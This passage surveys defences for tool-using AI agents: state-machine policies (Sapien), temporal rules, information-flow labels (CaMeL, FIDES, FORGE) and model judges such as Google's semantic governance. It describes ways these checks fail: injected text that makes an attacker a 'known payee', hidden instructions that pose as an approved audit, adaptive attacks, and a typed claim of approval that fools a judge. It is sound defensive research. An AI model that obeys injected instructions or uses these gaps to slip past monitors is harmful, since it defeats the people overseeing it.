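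Sapien enforces a policy by converting it into a state machine and keeping every interpretation of the agent's history that still fits. Suppose the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and each job starts with a search of the inbox. After two searches, either search could belong to either job, so Sapien keeps both pairings. When the agent forwards the invoice, Sapien discards the pairing in which the forwarding job's search didn't return that invoice. Sapien blocks any call that fits none of the remaining interpretations.

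Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with lists of permitted tools under the same worst-case assumption as before, an attacker in full control of the agent. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every yes-or-no check, and that a hole filled from text the attacker controls would permit everything. The figures are the shares of attacks that each policy ruled out:

| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon sample, tool list | Toolathlon sample, Sapien |
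|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

The Toolathlon sample has only 40 attacks, so the differences between models may not mean much. On the full set of 212, tested only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6%, about twice as many as the tool list did. More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning, such as false content in the right file. Most of the others on Toolathlon succeeded because the model had written a less strict policy than the language allows, for instance by naming a folder but not the file.

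The policies slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. Depending on the model, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On the Toolathlon sample, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Failures often occurred because the policy model wrongly predicted data it hadn't been given. For example, one predicate checked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

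Sapien's larger drawback is the time it adds. A deterministic check takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took between 43 and 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, and most of those tasks take five turns or fewer. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, the average time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Fewer turns offset part of the delay, since agents needed about a fifth fewer turns with Sapien on tasks they completed both with and without it.

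### When the history is missing

Rules about earlier actions only work if the system records those actions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (October 2026) tested which rules the records of existing benchmarks could support in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which Dogwood's operators are also based on, and used an existing program, MonPoly, to check recorded runs against them. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each combine tool calls that look harmless individually. No agent ran during the study, so it shows which runs the rules would flag but not how an agent would respond to a refusal.

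Five general rules each required an earlier approval for one type of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and, in runs with GPT-4o, 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, a rate far too high for automatic blocking.

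These figures are of little use for judging approval rules, though, because the recorded runs contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. Every risky action therefore lacked an approval, and a list of risky keywords would have given the same results. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask users before making changes, the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't show how well an approval rule separates attacks from legitimate work either.

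The researchers also tried a rule that needed only information the runs did contain. For every payee *p*,

transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*),

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". The agent may pay only someone who has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this flagged 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the rule that flagged every transfer. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs in that comparison, but across 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

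Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rule. In the text the agent read, they planted one line formatted to look like a directory entry with the attacker's account. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99%. The corrected rule accepts a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent made. This stopped all the planted lines without changing detection or false alarms. The two versions performed identically without the attack, so a benchmark that omitted it would have rated them equally safe.

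Dogwood's response events already link each result to the call that produced it, but that doesn't make the result trustworthy. An attacker could send the user one cent, appear as a genuine sender in the next transaction lookup, and so become a known payee.

Kekatos and colleagues' main conclusion is that monitoring depends as much on what the event record contains as on what the policy language can express. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source, an approval identifier and the state before and after the action. None of the benchmarks they checked for these fields records real timestamps, so none can test a rule such as "approved within the past hour".

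### The three test cases as sequences

The rule for the unapproved deletion (case 3) has the same form as the rule for the share sale, but it names the table instead of the stock and uses `since` so that each approval covers only one deletion. The engine must receive the approval as an event, so if a manager agrees in a chat that the gateway doesn't handle, the engine finds no approval and blocks the deletion.

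For the two emails, a company could forbid outside email once the agent has read a confidential file. If the file tool returns each file's classification, the rule in Dogwood would be roughly:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"ReadFile"::response{
    output.classification: "confidential"
  }
}
unless { context.input.recipient like "*@example.com" };
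```

This stops both the injected email (case 1) and the mistaken one (case 2), even if the agent pastes the file's contents into the message.

Sapien handles the cases differently because its policy comes from the user's request. If the user asks for a summary of a vendor's document to be emailed to a given address, the policy can permit one email to that address and no other, which stops the injected email. Its protection against the mistaken email depends on how clearly the user identified the recipient. If the user gave only a first name and two contacts share it, Sapien permits an email to either contact. It refuses a deletion unrelated to the task, but permits one the user asked for and leaves any further approval to a separate policy.

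The Dogwood rule for email can also block harmless messages. Suppose an agent reads a confidential contract at nine in the morning and, in the same session, a colleague asks it at noon to send a supplier the office's opening hours. The rule blocks the email even though it contains nothing from the contract, because the rule checks only what happened earlier. If the rule looked back only an hour, it would allow the noon email, but it would also allow one containing the contract. Starting a new session for each task would reduce false alarms, provided that nothing confidential carries over.

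The rule can also miss real leaks. AWS says the engine records a response shortly after the call finishes, so an email sent in that gap could escape the prohibition. Matching the request instead would close the gap, but a request doesn't include the file's classification.

A larger problem is data that moves through steps the gateway doesn't record. An agent with a command line can copy a confidential inventory over a harmless report, as in the example from *Tether*. If the copying happens outside the gateway, the engine has no record that the agent touched a confidential file, so it allows the email with the "report". The agent might also read the file through the proper tool, save notes from it and end its session. When another session opens the notes, they have no classification and the new session's history is empty, so the rule permits the agent to email them to anyone.

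## Rules that follow untrusted and sensitive data

The policy engine could stop that email if the notes inherited the label "confidential" from the file. It would check the label when another session tried to send the notes, even if that session's history was empty. In this method, called information-flow control, software labels data at its source, passes the labels on to everything derived from it, and checks them when the agent acts.

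Labels are also the best argument for using one language against all three threats. Injections and leaks both depend on where data came from and where it is going. Labels can also help prevent unsafe tool use, because a rule can require that an action trace back to a particular approval.

### Two kinds of label

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) pointed out that most access controls checked only immediate access to a file and ignored where its contents could go next. In Denning's model, every object has a security class, and a flow relation specifies which classes may pass information to which others. When a program combines data from two objects, the result gets the lowest class that is at least as restrictive as both, called their join and written ⊔. If every pair of classes has a join and a greatest lower bound, the classes form a lattice.

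Agents need labels of two kinds. Confidentiality records whether data is secret, and integrity records whether its source is trusted. *SPA* (2026) traces the first to the Bell–LaPadula security model and the second to the Biba model. With two values for each, the lattice has four labels:

```
              (untrusted, secret)
               /              \
 (untrusted, public)      (trusted, secret)
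               \              /
              (trusted, public)
```

Data may move up the diagram but not down. The join takes the more restrictive value on each side:

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

A summary that draws on a vendor's web page and an internal merger plan is therefore both untrusted and secret.

Denning showed that if every step respects the flow relation, so does any sequence of steps. An engine that keeps labels up to date can therefore check an action's labels instead of searching the history for a dangerous pattern.

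A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers instead of a single level. The join of two reader lists is their intersection. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Labels are awkward to use with language models because one untrusted email in the context could influence everything the model writes afterwards. Two systems from 2025 deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

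Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The system divides work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. For example, a plan might read a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's address there, and send a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but can plant a false address. CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and permitted readers, and a Python function checks them before the message is sent.

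The program exists before any tool runs, so Nikolaou and colleagues can check it in advance. Their extension converts it into a state machine and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that disconnects a computer from the network without approval. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, which rules out requests such as "do the jobs in Alice's email".

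*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the agent's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or read the contents itself. If the model reads the contents, its context takes on the more restrictive label.

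For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the agent reads only that answer. An attacker who controls the emails can therefore influence the agent's plan by one bit, and a policy may allow that much influence. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool.

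FIDES has two basic policies. A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context, and data may go only to people on its list of readers. With these policies switched on, no injection in AgentDojo achieved a forbidden action, whereas 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. The cost was high with GPT-4o, the model used in most of the tests:

| Harmless tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
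|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Other failures were deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and an injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in data it reads.

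FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, does not prevent what Denning called implicit flows, in which a choice reveals a secret without copying it. For example, if an agent books a public meeting room only when a secret merger is going ahead, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the merger. Preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret, so FIDES tracks only direct transfers of data.

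### How FORGE applies labels

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, leaves it to the author of the policy to define labels and how they spread. A policy in Datalog works on facts, such as `UntrustedInput(v3)`, which means that event *v3* brought in untrusted text. Rules derive further facts from these. The policy for the injected email (case 1) is:

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
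HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).

Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. This definition is recursive, so taint passes through any number of steps. Secrecy spreads in the same way. The last rule denies an action that sends something outside if the action is tainted and carries a secret.

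The `DependsOn` facts come from an event graph, whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. FORGE wraps the functions that call the model and the tools. Each time one runs, FORGE adds the event to the graph and links it to the events that may have influenced it. A model's reply, for instance, depends on every message the model received. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it until the graph contains everything the action depends on. It then gives the Datalog engine facts about the action, the identity behind it and the graph. A denial overrides any permission, and the agent receives the reason for the denial.

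In case 1 the graph grows as follows:

| Event | What happens | Tainted | HasSecret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message sets up the agent | No | No |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary of a vendor's document | No | No |
| v2 | The agent asks to read the document | No | No |
| v3 | The file system returns it, with the hidden instruction | Yes | No |
| v4 | The agent asks to read a confidential file | Yes | No |
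| v5 | The file system returns the confidential file | Yes | Yes |
| v6 | The agent proposes an email to an outside address | Yes | Yes |

All three conditions of the last rule hold at *v6*, so FORGE blocks the email. The confidential file counts as tainted at *v5*, even though nobody tampered with it, because the agent requested it after reading the vendor's document.

A dependency graph differs from a log when several agents work at once. If one agent reads a secret while another writes to a customer, a log lists the read and then the message, but the graph connects them only if something passed between the agents. Palumbo and colleagues also used the graph to make a coding agent scan its code for security flaws before publishing it. A scan counts only for the edits it depends on, so code edited after a scan must be scanned again before it is published.

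### All three cases in Datalog

For the mistaken email (case 2), the author drops the condition about taint:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

As before, this broader rule also blocks confidential files on their way to the company's outside lawyer. A list of readers for each file solves that problem:

```
Carries(e, f) :- FileContents(e, f).
Carries(e, f) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Carries(e', f).

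Deny(a) :- SendsTo(a, r), Carries(a, f), not MayRead(r, f).
```

The agent can send the contract to the lawyer if she is on the contract's list, but not to the contact with a similar name unless he is on it too. The company has to keep those lists accurate. An injection could still make the agent send the contract to the lawyer at the wrong time, but not to anyone who isn't on the list.

The unapproved deletion (case 3) uses the missing-approval rule, made specific to a table:

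```
Approved(e, t) :- ApprovalResult(e, t).
Approved(e, t) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Approved(e', t).

Deny(a) :- DropsTable(a, t), ProductionTable(t), not Approved(a, t).
```

The approval passes along the graph just as taint does. As in Cedar, the approval (`ApprovalResult`) has to come from the company's approval system. Labels alone would stop a deletion prompted by untrusted text, but not one by an agent that misread a trusted request, because that agent's label would be clean.

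All three cases now share one notation, one graph and one engine, but the approval rule has two weaknesses. First, FORGE links events that *may* have influenced each other. For taint, extra links are conservative, as Palumbo and colleagues say, because they can cause more blocking. For approvals, an extra link can instead allow a deletion by connecting it to an unrelated approval. Second, the rule never uses up an approval, so one approval can cover several deletions. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so policy authors must handle timestamps by hand to express "once" or "within an hour", whereas Dogwood has operators for both.

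Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on a group of agents that answer questions about drug side effects. An agent had to get approval in its current session before querying a US government database of drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With enforcement, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. But the approval came from a tool, and each refusal included an instruction to keep calling that tool until it gave approval. The experiment shows that FORGE enforces the order of the steps, but it provides little evidence about human oversight.

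### Results on classified files and AgentDojo

The merger-plan experiment used files at four levels of secrecy. The hidden text was written to look like a compulsory audit that the company's security chief had already approved. Relying on a prompt failed in all five trials, while FORGE's policies failed in none. Under the rule for tainted secrets, the agent tried six times across the five trials to email data outside the company, and FORGE blocked every attempt.

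Two other configurations used Bell–LaPadula rules, which stop an agent from reading above its clearance or writing to anyone with a lower clearance. An agent with top-secret clearance tried nine times to send the plans and failed each time. An agent with a lower clearance never saw the plans. Enforcement raised the average time per task from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, partly because agents retried after a refusal.

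The experiment is small and hardly tests for false alarms. In the harmless task, the agent emailed an internal report to a colleague with sufficient clearance, and none of the policies forbade this. AgentDojo is a better test, with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times. The agent used GPT-4o, and in all four rows below a built-in defence repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

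| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FIDES's policy, enforced by FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance policy, enforced by FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy in the last row is not the rule for tainted secrets. It checks where individual arguments came from, and one of its rules, slightly shortened, is:

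```
Deny(a) :- IsSink(a), Tainted(a), DestValue(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

A sink is an action that sends data somewhere. The rule lets a tainted agent send an email if the address is anchored, meaning it comes from the user's request or another trusted source. Other rules require that the user asked for this type of action and, in most cases, for this particular target. If the user says "delete the largest file", the policy uses the tool's listing to identify the largest file and compares it with the agent's choice. Palumbo and colleagues had to refine this rule because an agent could list the files again after the deletion, find a new largest file and delete that too.

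Very few attacks had any effect under the provenance policy. Of the 43 that the benchmark counted as successful, FORGE had blocked 33. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't check.

The loss of useful work was much larger, with completion of harmless tasks falling by 21 points. Agents completed only 36 of the 151 harmless runs in which FORGE blocked something. With a simple list of permitted tools, agents completed more tasks, but the list let through over three times as many attacks by the benchmark's count. The 33.2% for FIDES's policy shouldn't count as a result for FIDES itself, because the experiment used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which doesn't hide data in variables.

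### Over-tainting

The low scores have a common cause. A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so a cautious system gives the output the join of every label there:

label(output) = label(*m*₁) ⊔ label(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*m*ₙ)

A join never makes a label less restrictive, so once the agent has read one untrusted page and one secret file, everything it writes in that conversation is labeled untrusted and secret. Security researchers call this label creep or over-tainting.

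Cautious labels therefore don't help the colleague who asked at noon for an email with the office's opening hours. The morning's contract is still in the agent's context, so the new email is labelled "secret". Within a single conversation, cautious labels have the same effect as Dogwood's rule, which forbids outside email once the agent has read a confidential file. They improve on that rule only when data stays separate, in variables, in files or with different agents. Tether, for example, keeps labels on files, so copying one file over another doesn't taint the agent's whole context.

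Dividing the work among several agents should therefore help. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with thousands of artificial tasks and no language model. It measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. That share fell as the number of agents rose from 5 to 20, and fell further when a few dedicated agents handled the sensitive tools. Direct connections between agents also helped, because a sensitive message that passes through a coordinator labels the coordinator too. But a fully connected group has many more links to monitor, and no arrangement eliminated the problem. The simulation doesn't show how many real tasks would fail, because a call under a sensitive label may still be allowed.

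A system can track data more finely by trying to find out which inputs influenced its output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone, so that it carries only their labels. *GIF* (2026) estimates the influence of individual tokens inside the model. Because influence isn't always harmful, *GIF* has a language model make the final decision, which gives up the certainty of a fixed rule.

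Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, avoid estimating influence and check the origin of each sensitive argument, much as FORGE's provenance policy does. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and decides where each argument may come from, such as the request itself, an authenticated sender whom the user named, or a protected account record. A fixed check then requires the value to appear in one of those places. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way, the results with GPT-4o-mini were:

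| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Progent completed only 6.7% of the harmless tasks in the same comparison. ROPE's result is the best evidence that tracking individual arguments can keep most of an agent's usefulness. However, ROPE addresses injection, and catching the mistaken email still requires confidentiality labels. The wrong address in that email might come from the company's own contact records, and a rule that trusts those records would accept it.

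Finer tracking can also miss real flows. Wen (2026) argues in *Ghost in the Agent* that matching exact text isn't enough, because data in an agent spreads through paraphrase, influence on decisions and memory that lasts between sessions. Wen's system looks for all three and found more flows than FIDES did across 400 test scenarios, but it can't block an action because it examines recorded runs.

**Lowering a label on purpose.** *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to lower a label. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification permits the release of restricted data. FIDES's yes-or-no answers can serve either purpose, since a single bit can't carry a useful injection or much of a secret. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits each release to one sender, one destination and one exact payload, and allows it only once. Such limits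 matter because every release is an exception to the rule that secrets don't flow to less restricted destinations, and an agent that could grant its own exceptions could bypass that rule.

**Human approval.** Kolluri and colleagues argue that people will always have to approve some actions, so a good measure of a policy is how rarely it requires approval. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but takes the policies into account when planning. Suppose a harmless email lists ten actions for the agent to take. If the agent reads the email, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each action. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email once. On AgentDojo, it reduced the number of human decisions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with earlier designs. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

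Those figures come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves correctly. If an attacker had added an eleventh job to the email, one careless endorsement would let the agent do that job too. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent endorsement for secrets, because whether private data may be sent out depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to have the user approve the specific action.

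### What the guarantee depends on

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it, on two conditions:

- Complete mediation: FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it has an effect. This is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor.
- Faithful observation: the facts that FORGE gives the policy engine correctly describe the events, their dependencies, the actions and the identities involved.

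The first condition fails if an agent's code opens a network connection that FORGE doesn't wrap. The second can fail if nobody has marked a confidential file as sensitive, because `HasSecret` is then false and the email goes out. It can also fail if a wrapped function starts several tasks at once and their messages reach the graph late, because the engine may evaluate an action before it has all the facts. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a missing label or link makes an action look safe, while a missing approval blocks the deletion.

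Some rules also depend on what a text means, which labels don't record. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, Alex's manager wants to know if he is free this week, and Alex's personal assistant drafts the reply. The manager may learn which days are free but not that Alex has a doctor's appointment, though both facts come from the same private calendar and messages. The policy handles this with a Datalog rule that calls a language model to check whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence. The model rejected a draft that mentioned the doctor, and the assistant rewrote it to give only the times. Although this rule is as precise as the others in the policy, its verdict can be wrong if the model misreads the draft.

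## Plain-language rules judged by a model

FORGE's policy for Alex's calendar uses a language model to answer one question about the draft and Datalog for everything else. Other designers would write the whole policy in plain English and have a second model, the judge, check each proposed tool call against it.

Many company rules depend on meaning, intent or tone. A company may forbid its agents to promise a delivery date, hint at unannounced results or answer a complaint sarcastically. The tool call that sends an email includes the recipient and the text, but no field records whether the text makes a promise. An engineer could add one, but filling it in would still require reading every email.

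Plain language also lets the people responsible for a rule write it themselves. A compliance officer who knows when the company may release its results can put that in a sentence, and change the sentence when the date moves. If someone has to translate the rule into Cedar first, the translation may be wrong and the officer may not be able to tell. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which has a model check an agent's calls against written policy and the conversation, argues that turning written rules into code involves the same uncertainty about their meaning as judging them at run time.

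*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that giving the rules directly to the agent reduces violations but leaves substantial errors. Developers can train and test a separate judge without changing the agent's model.

### How Google's judge checks a call

Google's semantic governance policies are the most prominent product of this type. They entered public preview on 29 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The policy engine uses a design by researchers Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

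Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the process, which runs as follows:

1. The agent sends the conversation to its model through Agent Gateway, Google's gateway for agents' traffic.
2. The model replies with a proposed tool call. The gateway holds the reply, identifies the agent and looks up the rules that apply to it.
3. The gateway passes the case to the policy engine. The judge model sees the user's current request, the chat history, the list of available tools, the company's rules and the proposed call.
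4. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and whether it complies with the company's rules. It must pass both checks.
5. If the call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message that gives a reason. The agent's program never receives the call, so it has nothing to run.

Google does not translate the rules into a formal language at any stage. The judge reads them as written.

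*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example in which the two checks catch different problems. A finance team's agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one company rule allows unreleased quarterly results to be sent only to company addresses. When an employee asks the agent to email the results to an outside investor, the call matches the request, but the company rule forbids it. When hidden text in a planning document tells the agent to delete some drafts, the company rule doesn't cover deletion, but the judge denies the call because the user never asked for it.

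Matching a call to a request is harder when the user delegates a lot. In one of Google's examples, Jordan tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". Sasha then sends an email telling assistants to forward all incoming mail to an outside address. Jordan authorised the agent to act on emails, so the judge has to decide which instructions in them are part of the job. No rule about tool names or arguments could make that distinction in general. Most people would easily see that Sasha's instruction isn't part of the job, and a good model probably would too, but a more ordinary-looking request would be harder to judge.

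The setup can also leave calls unchecked. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* warns that the engine doesn't support streamed replies, which arrive a piece at a time, and gives no verdict if the administrator hasn't listed the address of the agent's model service. If the engine is unavailable, the sample configuration blocks calls. Administrators can switch off the check against the user's request, or test rules in a dry run that logs verdicts without blocking anything.

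### What makes a good plain-language rule

Google Cloud's *Best practices* recommends writing rules with exact limits and the tools' own terms. One example of a good rule permits new cloud servers only in two named regions and for at most 72 hours. One example of a bad rule is "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours." Google objects that "angry" is subjective, that the rule gives no time zone, and that "give money back" doesn't match any argument name.

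This advice is sensible, but it weakens the case for plain language. Cedar could state the server rule in a few comparisons and prove that no request gets around it. Cedar can't express the rule about angry shoppers, but Google advises against writing that kind of rule. Plain language is most useful for rules that depend on meaning but have fairly clear limits, such as the one about unreleased results.

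Plain-language rules judged by a model are poorly suited to approvals. In another of Google's examples, an agent may not start a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The user says that a named vice-president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval, even though nobody has asked the vice-president. An employee could type the same sentence to skip the approval, whereas the Cedar rule for deleting a table requires a record from the company's approval system.

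### How accurate the judges are

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a forerunner of these systems. A model extracts security rules from an application's design documents and sorts them by whether they describe acceptable or unacceptable inputs or outputs. A program turns the rules into prompts with examples, and security engineers review the prompts. A model then uses them to judge the application's inputs and outputs. In tests with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each of two applications, 68% to 73% of GPT-4o's verdicts were correct. The best model at extracting rules, OpenAI's o1, found only 53% of the rules that engineers had identified for a human-resources application and 19% of those for a security team's application.

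*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) reports better results for a data-loss filter, which is unrelated to the system of the same name that checks tool calls. The filter reads what a developer types before the text reaches a coding agent, and looks for passwords, personal data and confidential business information. Its policy is a 106-line text file with eight categories of sensitive content, decision criteria and 12 examples. The judge returns "allow", "block" or "review".

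The researchers wrote the policy, refined it for about 15 minutes on one set of synthetic prompts, froze it, and then tested it once on 927 others. It stopped 355 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped (96.5%) and wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). The 96.5% counts "review" as a block, though the judge gave that answer in under 2% of cases. With only a one-line instruction to classify each prompt, the same model stopped 60.1%, so the policy text made a large difference.

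Park and colleagues also put the same policy into JSON, a structured data format. That version stopped 92.7% of sensitive prompts and 1.3% of harmless ones, both lower rates than the plain-language version's. They report that plain language was more accurate overall, at 96.8% compared with 90.7% for JSON. But the JSON version's two rates imply an accuracy of about 96.3%, so the formats may have been almost equal. Because a model read both versions, the experiment compares two ways of writing a prompt. It doesn't show how plain language compares with a formal language that a policy engine evaluates.

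The choice of judge mattered more than the format:

| Judge model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% across four models, which leaves out Llama. All four are small or inexpensive, and a stronger judge might do better. But changing the judge model in effect changes the policy, even if its text stays the same.

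Some of the errors came from the policy's wording. The policy blocks test credentials that follow a real format but allows obviously synthetic values. Five of the 17 false alarms were realistic-looking values clearly labelled as test data, which fit both descriptions. Cedar would always apply the prohibition, whereas a judge model has to infer which sentence the author meant to take priority and may not always reach the same answer. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents another judge that accepts free-form rules at run time, and reports that the judge hasn't been fully tested on poorly specified ones.

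Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, ran into similar trouble when they used models to judge how agents handle data. They gave the judges a separate scoring guide for each task and still found gaps in how the judges interpreted the guides. The judges scored finished runs and didn't block anything.

### A judge that reads the attacker's text

The main objection to judge models is that they are vulnerable to prompt injection, as the agent is, because an attacker may have written some of the text they read. Hiding tool results from the judge would help, but the judge needs them to apply some rules. For example, one of Google's sample rules allows shipping only to addresses the agent has already validated, and the judge can't check that without seeing the validation result.

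A separate judge helps because an attacker has to mislead two models instead of one. The judge also has a narrower job than the agent and doesn't have to complete the user's task. If the judge wrongly allows a call, Google's ordinary access controls still limit the agent to the permissions it already has.

It is unclear how much protection this gives against a determined attacker. Defences often do well against a fixed set of known attacks but much worse against an attacker who studies the defence and adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that such adaptive attacks defeated many published defences against prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defences for Google's Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. Both results are reasons to distrust a low error rate measured without an adaptive attacker, though neither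 comes from a test of Google's policy engine. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks. Google plans to test its feature on AgentDojo, according to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026). AgentDojo's standard attacks would be a useful start, but they weren't designed to fool this judge.

Verdicts can also vary when nobody is attacking. A judge that has refused a hundred emails to investors might still allow the next one. Pogorelec quotes Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, who says that verdicts can vary and recommends using the feature alongside other controls.

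### Letting a model supply the facts

A compromise is to have a model or detector answer a limited question and let a fixed rule decide what to do with the answer. AWS's customers can combine its Bedrock Guardrails detectors with their other policies in this way, and Microsoft's specification also accepts such evidence. Suppose a company's software scans each outgoing email for unreleased results and adds the finding to the Cedar request. A rule could then be:

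```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
unless { context.input.recipient like "*@example.com" }
unless { context has scan && context.scan.unreleasedResults == "none" };
```

The rule blocks every outside email unless the scan ran and found nothing, so it still blocks the email if the detector crashes before finishing the scan. Cedar's analysis can prove that this holds for every request. Arguments in the email about urgency or seniority can't change the rule.

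The proof doesn't cover whether the detector is right when it answers "none". If it missed sensitive emails as often as Park and colleagues' filter missed sensitive prompts, about one in 28 would get through. An attacker who could fool the detector would get more of them through. But as with Sapien's yes-or-no checks, a wrong answer can't permit anything that other rules forbid.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole policy. Its system describes each proposed call in a record with fixed fields, each with a short list of possible values. Ordinary software fills in most of what it can look up, such as whether the task permits this tool or whether an approval request is still open. A model fills in the fields that require reading, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. Further fields combine the others with "and", "or" and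 "not". Fixed rules then allow or deny the call based on the record alone.

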